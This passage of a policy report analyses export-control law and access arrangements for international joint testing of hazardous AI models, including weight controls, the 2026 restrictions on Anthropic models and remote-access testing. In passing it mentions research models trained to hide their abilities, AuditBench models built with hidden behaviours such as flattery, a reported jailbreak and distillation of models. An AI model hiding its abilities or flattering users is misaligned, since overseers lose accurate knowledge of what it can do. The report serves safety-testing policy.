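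Under the last exclusion, a developer could train an open-weight model further and keep the result secret without bringing it under the entry, provided that the extra training stayed within an allowance. The Bureau's preamble puts the allowance at 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher. Mondaq's summary gives lower figures, 10²⁵ operations or 10%. A separate limit on fine-tuning by approved data centres also uses 25%, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The discrepancy does not matter for joint tests, because realistic fine-tuning runs are thousands of times smaller than either figure.

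### The four cases under the rule

An unreleased frontier model with its safeguards in place (case 1) needed a licence or an exception if it was above the threshold and ahead of the best open model. The same model without its safeguards (case 2) did too, since removing them hardly changes the number of operations. Treating the two alike makes sense when the recipient gets the weights.

Whether the entry covered a capability-raised model (case 3) depended on the base model. If a developer fine-tuned a closed model that was already covered, the result stayed covered. A small fine-tuning file for that model was probably covered too, since it consists of values learned in training. If the developer started from open weights, the result was almost always exempt, however dangerous it had become.

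A misaligned research model built on open weights (case 4) was exempt for the same reason. The operation counts below assume Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and apply the usual rule of thumb for training compute.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Allowance in Mondaq's summary | 10²⁵ |
| Allowance in the Bureau's preamble | 2 × 10²⁵ |
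| Original training of Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The 4E091 line | 10²⁶ |

Suppose researchers train Llama to hide its abilities, using 10 million tokens of examples. To exceed even the smaller allowance, they would have to train on 4.1 trillion tokens, which is about 400,000 times as many and more than a quarter of what Meta used to build the model. The finished model would also be exempt because the original training and the fine-tuning together come to well under 10²⁶ operations.

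This is a good result for the misaligned model, because institutes could have exchanged it without a licence. But the same rule exempts a version of Llama fine-tuned on a billion tokens of virology, because that training uses about 1/4,000 of the smaller allowance. A rule based on counting operations treats both models the same. To license hazardous artifacts, regulators would have to assess what the fine-tuning was for and what the model can now do.

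### Which institutes were exempt

4E091 had only one licence exception, a new one called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It applied to organisations with headquarters in one of 19 listed places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Bureau would review applications for anyone else under a presumption of denial. One passage of the preamble applies that presumption to every application for weights, but the regulation, as AGORA reproduces it, applies the presumption only to recipients based outside the listed places.

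| Member of the Network | Position if an American developer sent it controlled weights |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No licence, if storage met the security conditions |
| European Commission | Probably the same, since its headquarters are in Belgium |
| Singapore | Licence needed, with denial presumed |
| Kenya | Licence needed, with denial presumed |
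| United States | No export |

Singapore's absence from the Bureau's list would have mattered most, since its institute has had a leading part in every joint exercise. The other five institutes on record as running models in July 2025 could have used the exception, and so could a small company in Madrid. The Bureau chose countries based on whether their governments had taken steps against diversion and whether local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Neither criterion measures how well a government institute guards a file.

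Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were on the list, so the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels could have received a model that it was not allowed to pass to the Polish authorities, for example.

The Bureau recognised only the new exception for 4E091, so safety institutes could not use the general exception in American export law for agencies of cooperating governments, which would have been the natural one for them. Singapore's institute would have had to apply for a licence like any other foreign buyer.

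Institutes in unlisted countries had a way round this. The exception covered companies from listed countries even when they stored the weights elsewhere, except in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the American category for states under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia. An American cloud company could have kept the weights in a secure data centre in Singapore or Nairobi and let the local institute query the model over a network without giving it a copy.

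Exempt institutes would have had conditions to meet as well. By 15 January 2026, any facility that stored controlled weights under the exception had to satisfy three sets of security rules:

- The building had to meet the standards that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An assessor with American accreditation had to certify this every year, and the server area could have no windows.
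- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection.
- Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting. People who had worked for the government or military of a Group D:5 country were to be left out of consideration, and those who had worked for its companies needed extra checks.

The data limit would have affected testers most directly. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow one built for a defined purpose, such as answering prompts. For a file the size of Llama 3.1 405B (810 gigabytes), the threshold is about 51 kilobytes a second. A tester reading text would stay far below this, but one recording the model's internal values, at 32 kilobytes per token for a single layer, would exceed it at two tokens a second. The tests that benefit most from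 having the weights on site would therefore have needed specially reviewed connections.

These conditions are demanding for a small government body, and an ally might resent having to show its certificates to Washington. For joint testing, they are still the best part of the rule, because they address theft, which is the main risk once an honest institute has a copy and which allied status does not prevent.

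### Visiting testers and foreign models

The rule relaxed the controls on deemed exports for permanent regular employees of organisations based in a listed country, whatever their citizenship. A Kenyan citizen with a permanent job at the UK's institute could have worked on controlled weights during a visit to California, but another Kenyan citizen employed by Kenya's institute would have needed a licence. Bringing foreign testers to the model instead of sending the model abroad would therefore not have avoided the restrictions based on the country list.

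The rule also covered models trained outside the United States. If a foreign developer trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to American export law, that law applied to the weights too, wherever they were going. Fine-tuning the model or storing it at lower precision did not exempt it. If a French company had trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips, and the French institute wanted to share the weights with Singapore, the institute would have needed a licence from Washington, which would have presumed denial. The Bureau argued that foreign weights are as dangerous as American ones. This is true, but the rule would have let one member of the Network block exchanges between the others.

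### Repeal, and the chip rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, two days later. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of the Bureau told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

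The rule also capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the objections on record were mostly about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the rule signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission complained that the rule would reduce dozens of countries to second-tier status. Commerce cited stifled innovation and burdensome requirements. These objections don't show that the control on model weights was a mistake. Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under that control, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

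The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to take effect when published in the Federal Register, which was due on 19 November. It removes entry 4E091, the extension to foreign-made models and the exception for allies (National Law Review, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the Bureau's statement that the old rule "has never been enforced".

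The law firms' accounts of the new rule give no sign of a replacement control on weights. The rule mainly concerns companies from Group D:5 countries and Macau that rent computing power in foreign data centres. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this amount is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule affects AI models indirectly, because the licence is for the chips and the model needs none of its own. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement also covers computing power for a customer elsewhere who trains or supplies models for a user in a restricted country.

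Testing would seldom reach the limit. Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of eleven H100s, so 750 of them could run more than 60 copies at once. In any case, no member of the Network is in Group D:5.

A separate part of the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. If Singapore's institute bought its own servers to run a hazardous model, the supplier would need a licence for the servers, though the control list no longer has an entry for the model's weights. This is odd if the concern is diversion, since a file is much easier to copy and send on than a rack of chips.

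The US government can still restrict a particular transfer. Older rules require a licence for exports that the sender knows will support weapons of mass destruction, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. But officials use these powers case by case, so an institute can't plan a joint test around them.

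The new rule could also set a precedent on remote access. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new rule makes a large exception to that advice, and that Congress has not passed a bill meant to give the Bureau the authority. If the new position survives in court, officials might try a similar argument about remote use of a model. The AI Diffusion Rule had left such use unrestricted, and the Network's plans depend more on remote use than on transferring weights.

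### European and British law

The EU and the UK already treat electronic transfers as exports. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under it, an exporter needs authorisation to send listed software or technology outside the Union electronically, or to make it available for download there. British law also covers electronic transfers of listed items. An institute that emailed a controlled file abroad from Paris or London would therefore be exporting it.

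Neither the EU nor Britain has had an equivalent of 4E091. The EU updated its list in 2025, adding quantum computers among other things, but not model weights. A European or British institute would usually need a licence only if its file contained something already on the list, or if officials told it that the recipient might use the file for weapons. A model trained on unpublished instructions for making a listed nerve agent might meet the first condition, since the weights could hold controlled information in another form, but the law was not written with this in mind. As in American law, information already in the public domain is exempt.

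EU governments could act without waiting for EU-wide controls. The regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security, so France could require a licence for hazardous weights leaving its territory. But most items move freely within the Union, so a French rule would have limited effect if someone could export the same file from Luxembourg.

One of the EU's general export authorisations, which works like an American licence exception, lets companies send most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea was on the American list for model weights but isn't on the EU's, and Singapore and Kenya are on neither. If each government licensed hazardous models using its own list of allies, whether a joint test with eight institutes was lawful could depend on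 which country the model was sent from.

### The exemption for reporting software flaws

Export controls have already had to accommodate security testing once. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items and then put them into national law. In 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its lists, meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer behaves. It did so to restrict sales of surveillance tools to repressive governments. But the entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a security flaw in its software.

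In 2017 the members exempted two activities from the technology controls. The first, vulnerability disclosure, is reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second, cyber incident response, is exchanging the information those people need to deal with an attack. The correction took four years, longer than the one for saxitoxin, and the United States did not add it to its own rules until 2021.

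The exemption depends on what the sender is doing and on the recipient's job, not on a list of countries. A German researcher can report a flaw to an engineer in Nairobi as easily as to one in London. A similar exemption for testing would let Singapore and Kenya take part because of the work their institutes do, which the American list of allies did not allow.

The 2017 exemption is a weaker precedent for handing over models, because it covers information about software flaws but keeps finished systems for delivering intrusion software under export control. A flaw also stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it, while a model that can design a pathogen remains dangerous as long as somebody has a copy. A copy of the exemption for AI would cover test results, transcripts and details of successful attacks on safeguards. These are worth exempting so that an institute that finds a weakness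 can tell the developer and its partners the same day, but the weights of a hazardous model need stricter terms.

A licence exception for joint testing could take most of its terms from the AI Diffusion Rule. It could name the institutes that qualify, limit them to measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, and require permission before they pass the model on. An institute from any country would qualify by meeting the storage and vetting conditions. Singapore could probably meet them if it chose to pay for the facility. Kenya might find a facility too expensive for an occasional test, but it could send staff to a partner's facility if the exception also covered deemed exports.

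An exemption for allied countries would help only where a licence is required, and since November 2026 no entry on the American list has applied to model weights themselves. To create an entry for hazardous artifacts, the Bureau would have to replace the number of training operations with a description of the model: whether its developer has released it, whether it still has its safeguards, and what it has learned since its base model became public. Officials would need someone to test the model before deciding, and the American institute is the obvious candidate.

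## Testing at home before any foreign access

Officials can't sensibly license a model for export until they know what it can do, so the developer's own government has a reason to test it before any foreign institute does. Under a home-first rule, that government tests a new model alone, uses what it learns to protect its own systems, and then decides which other countries may have access. The United States moved close to such a rule in 2026. That year, the British institute, which had tested American models before release since 2024, did not get to test at least one of the most capable models before its release.

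The case for the rule is strongest for hacking. Anyone with access to a model that finds unknown software flaws can use it to find them, and every extra organisation with access adds employees and computers that an attacker could exploit. If the home government has the model for a month before others do, it can search its own networks and repair the flaws it finds. It can also order the developer to delay a release, which a foreign institute can't. Its intelligence agencies know which attacks its adversaries can already carry out, so they can judge how much the model would add. The argument is weaker for biology, because officials have no equivalent of a software patch to install during the month.

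### The executive order of 2 June

The American version appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency must decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer that joins may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House.

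The order doesn't specify whether a foreign safety institute can be a trusted partner. Its stated aims in choosing partners are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, which suggest banks or power grid operators more than testers. A developer that followed the sequence would make the British institute wait until the Americans had finished.

In 2024 the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together. Testing one after the other loses much of the benefit of a second team. In the Network's first pilot, Singapore's maths score was several points too low, and Singapore discovered this only because two other teams had run the same test. If American testers made a similar mistake while working alone, the US government could decide who gets the model before anyone noticed.

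The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require licences for two of them.

### The June letters

The models in this dispute have confusingly similar names. Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have similar technical foundations (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, but gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Fable 5 therefore resembles case 1, except that Anthropic had already released it, and Mythos 5 is closer to case 2. Some press accounts date Mythos 5 to April, when only the preview existed.

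According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In American export law, "foreign person" also includes organisations incorporated abroad, so the letter applied to every foreign safety institute. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers.

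People involved disagree about what prompted the letter. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later declined to confirm this to Congress. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

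The next three weeks changed who could use the models several times.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Partners approved by Anthropic |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with talks about adding foreign ones |

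Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the letter lobbying the White House for an exemption, but an unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide rather than to Britain alone, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the letter ended that offer within days.

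Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. All the partners were American. A British citizen working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British government tester couldn't. Commerce could have exempted allied institutes in the same way, by adding them to the annex, but it chose not to.

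A third letter followed on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on whether this letter also freed Mythos 5 from restrictions. Chatham House says it lifted them for both models, but S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions it only for Fable 5. If the requirement for Mythos 5 remained in force, a foreign institute still needed Washington's permission by law. Otherwise, it needed only Anthropic's, though the company was consulting Washington about foreign partners anyway. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

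In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing a letter. It called this a "short-term step".

### Mythos 5.1 and the dispute over British access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. The UK's institute did not test it before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. According to The Indian Express, the institute also said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model.

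Anthropic has not confirmed why it withheld Mythos 5.1. It said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, and declined to say more. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this but had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report. Their suspicion is plausible given the events of June, but Anthropic might also have acted on its own initiative, to avoid a second letter or because it hadn't finished its checks.

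On 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited an unnamed senior US official and another unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the report. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that an unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request very probably happened, since officials of both governments described it, but its wording and date aren't public.

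In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes the American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release at the beginning of September. Both could be true if OpenAI shared Astra only after an American review, in which case the policy delayed the British test but didn't prevent it. Alternatively, officials may have adopted the policy later than the quotation implies.

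Access returned on 12 October. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any other model. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report, says the announcement reversed a US policy that required White House approval first. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan's lobbying led to the reversal.

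Narayan based his confidence on "the conversations we've had" with Washington. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British testing had relied on voluntary agreements with developers since the institute's early days, but these agreements had not prevented the interruption.

### Whether remote access is an export

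The 12 June letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain the item.

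The second ground is a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but none of the Network's members. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says nobody had used these powers before to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could argue that a user who appears to be in London may be working for Chinese intelligence. That worry is reasonable for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but not for a government institute whose staff the developer already knows.

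Commerce had sent many "is informed" letters to chip companies. In April 2025, for example, it told Nvidia that exports of its H20 chip to China needed a licence, and the only public record was the company's filing to investors, according to The National Law Review. Those letters concerned goods that would leave the country, whereas foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had only remote access, and the weights stayed on servers in the United States.

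To treat this as an export, Commerce has to show that the user receives controlled technology. Mayer Brown explains that American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter never identified that item. Commerce had also never before claimed control over a model itself. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only model weights, not remote use.

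The Bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export when the provider transfers neither technology nor source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website when it sent the letter. A member of Congress could also argue that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Bureau power over remote use, would be largely pointless if the Bureau already had that power.

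The Bureau's rules on deemed exports raise the same difficulty, because they apply only to a "release" of controlled technology. In 2016 the Bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, and that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that reading a model's answers without seeing its weights or source code probably isn't a release.

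Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can use distillation, putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. Some of the original's ability then crosses the border even though the weights don't. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

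That comparison is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. But distillation is a weak reason to stop an institute's tests, at home or abroad, because the developer can log the institute's questions and limit their number.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, avoids the problem of release. A model's individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Commerce did not rely on this theory in June, but the theory could affect safety institutes more than most users because their testers ask for such answers on purpose. A developer might then need a licence for some transcripts even if the tester's access to the model was legal.

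No court has ruled on any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers dated 31 July. Commerce can therefore send a similar letter without any ruling against it. The November 2026 chip rule has since applied related reasoning to rented computing power.

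The doubtful legal basis did not protect foreign institutes in practice. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but complied the day it arrived. A developer with a federal licence at stake is unlikely to defy the Bureau to help a foreign tester, and a lawsuit takes longer than most pre-release tests.

### Washington's reasons and its allies' objections

The letter called the technologies it covered "essential to the national security of the United States", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Reuters obtained a copy of the letter. Kim (2026) reports from that copy in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick feared misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

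Kessler gave the fullest defence of the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his Bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce and cited the American safety institute, then called CAISI. If the institute did supply the assessment, one member of the Network provided the grounds for cutting off the others. Kessler also said that is-informed letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce could therefore shut out allied governments without the agreement of the State Department, which manages relations with them.

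He then connected the letters to the voluntary previews in the executive order. He told the committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer deciding whether to let the British test a model first has to consider that warning, even though the order calls the previews voluntary.

In September the reason was different. The senior official who spoke to Politico said that Washington wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "they're American companies". This is the home-first argument stated plainly, and it is better than the reasons given in June. Fable 5 had already been on public sale for three days when the letter arrived, and the British had tested its safeguards for weeks, so taking the model away from the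 British could not give the United States a head start.

European leaders objected mostly to the treatment of allies and to the suddenness. The European Commission called security a shared problem and said measures should not discriminate against partners. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would be hurt if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He also pushed for a scheme of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

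British ministers were milder in public. After each setback in September, the government said that the risks "do not stop at national borders". After the second, it added that the institute was still working closely with the US government. Privately, officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift. Chatham House objected more directly on security grounds, arguing that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis.

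In June, a White House official replied only that the White House had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to resolving its concerns about Anthropic's model. That doesn't answer the Commission's complaint about discrimination. Officials could have replied that every extra user adds risk, and that spies target people in allied governments too. But the exemption of 26 June weakens that argument, because the long list of private companies it covers is harder to guard than one government institute with a few vetted testers.

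### Stopping a joint test without touching the weights

Suppose the British and Japanese institutes had started a joint hacking test of Mythos 5 on 10 June, over a network connection to Anthropic's servers. Even if both governments and Anthropic wanted the test and no weights had left the United States, on 12 June Anthropic would have had to disconnect both institutes or obtain licences for them.

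If testers lost access to the model halfway through an evaluation, they would still have their transcripts but couldn't repeat a task. Some failed attempts come from faults in the test environment, as in the Network's July 2025 exercise, and without rerunning them, the testers can't tell how many failures reflect the model's real ability. The interruption can therefore make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

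The safeguards that other proposals rely on would not have helped. Advance notice, a ban on retransfer and a windowless server room all guard against a recipient losing or misusing a copy, and here the recipients had no copy. Remote access gives away less than any other form of sharing, but for that reason it also leaves the home state with the most control after sharing has begun.

Very few states hold that control. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 35, while no other country had more than eight, according to Stanford figures cited by The National Law Review. If every government adopted a home-first rule, the United States or China would be first to test almost every model worth testing, and the other members of the Network would depend on what one of the two chose to share.

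Institutes can avoid the problem by testing open-weight models, as the Network has mostly done, because nobody can withdraw a file that the institutes have already downloaded. But open-weight models lag behind the most capable ones. In July 2026 the American institute judged GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, to be about level with an American model released six months earlier. Joint tests of open-weight models may therefore measure a danger half a year after it first appears. The lag matters much less for misaligned research models built on open weights (case 4), because testers need them to behave deceptively, not to be the most capable available.

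A government that wants to test first could set a date when its exclusive access ends unless it gives written reasons for an extension, and name the partner institutes that gain access on that date. It could also let any test already under way finish unless it finds a specific danger in that test. The executive order's 30-day limit would be tolerable if the order named the partner institutes. As written, the order limits only how long the US government has the model before other trusted partners do, and no foreign institute has a right to be one of those partners.

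## Testing a model without handing it over

A foreign institute with permission to test a model doesn't need a copy of it. Its testers can query the model remotely or work at the holder's site, while the weights stay on the holder's computers. This should be the norm for hazardous models, because a test lasts a few weeks but a copy remains a risk for as long as the model is dangerous.

The risk of theft also grows with each copy. Suppose each facility has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief (an invented figure). If six institutes each keep a copy for two years, the chance that at least one of them loses it is more than one in five. If all six test the model at one institute, the chance is about one in 25. If they connect to the developer's own servers instead, they add no copies.

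### Smallpox in two laboratories

Virologists have worked this way with smallpox for decades. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their stocks or gave them up, and by 1984 only two acknowledged holding live virus. Today the two holders are the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in Russia.

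WHO's member states voted at the 1999 World Health Assembly to let both laboratories keep the virus for research, and they have put off destroying the stocks several times since. An international committee of scientists reviews proposed experiments with live virus, and WHO inspects both sites about every two years. WHO recommends that no other laboratory hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA at one time.

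Outside researchers therefore take their work to where the smallpox virus is kept. In the early 2000s, US Army scientists based in Maryland infected monkeys with smallpox at the Atlanta laboratory because they needed an animal to test treatments on. The company that developed the drug tecovirimat didn't need its own stock of the virus, since staff in Atlanta tested the drug against live virus. US regulators approved the drug in 2018.

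The committee would be the most useful part to copy. It asks whether an experiment needs live virus at all, and an institute that requests weights should likewise have to explain whether its tests need them. The scheme also rests on resolutions and recommendations, so the Network could adopt something like it without a treaty. But everyone else depends on the two states that already had the virus, much as foreign testers depend on the US government for access to American models.

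The scheme has also missed at least one stock. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some still holding live virus. Copies of a file are far easier to leave behind than vials, so the approach works best for weights that have never left their developer.

### Remote access

In a remote test, the developer opens an account for the institute and chooses which version of the model the institute can query. The institute tests a version with safeguards to measure what an ordinary user could get from the model, and a version without them to measure what the model can do. The developer can log every question and close the account within minutes.

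Press accounts can make this kind of testing sound like a transfer of the models themselves. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes agreements under which the American and British institutes will evaluate models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the article does not indicate that either institute will receive weights. CyberScoop similarly wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "turned over their models" to government researchers.

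A test of this kind can be quick. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos for evaluation when Anthropic first withheld it from release, and the institute published an evaluation within a week. CEPA doesn't say how the institute accessed the model, but it was most likely over a network connection.

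The main drawback is that the developer can read the questions. It may later train on them, even by accident, and a government's questions about nerve agents could reveal what that government knows. The institute also has to trust that the model behind the account is the one the developer will release.

The developer also takes a risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious tester could use a model with its safeguards removed to help with a real cyberattack. They recommend temporary accounts, records of who did what, and access limited to what each tester's job requires. These precautions are standard in other kinds of audit and should usually be enough for a government institute with a few dozen vetted staff.

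### Copying a model through its answers

Remote access still leaves the risk of distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. DeepSeek described doing this with its own R1 model in a 2025 paper. The company fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by R1, and the small models became much better at mathematics and programming.

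Copying a narrow habit takes far fewer answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden behaviours to test detection methods. For half of these models, they had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed act out a behaviour, such as flattering the user, in 3,000 conversations. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and 3,000 ordinary conversations, and Llama took on the behaviour.

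The holder of a model can respond by limiting queries. A limit of 12,000 answers would cover a test of 1,000 questions with ten samples each, plus 2,000 answers for reruns, and is 1.5% of what DeepSeek used. But some joint tests are much larger. Testing on the French cyber questions in the Network's second exercise produced 130,000 samples, about a sixth of DeepSeek's number.

A limit that allows a serious test will therefore make it hard to copy a model's general ability, but not a narrow skill. This matters most for a capability-raised model (case 3), because the narrow skill makes it dangerous. The holder of such a model should score the answers on its own machines and send back only the scores. Even if the testing institute is honest and has no reason to distil the model, a thief who broke into its computers could train on the transcripts stored there.

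Finer access can also leak information about the model itself. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token can reveal details of its size and design. This is more a commercial problem for the developer than a safety problem, and the developer can limit it by rounding the probabilities or returning only a few of them.

### Visiting testers

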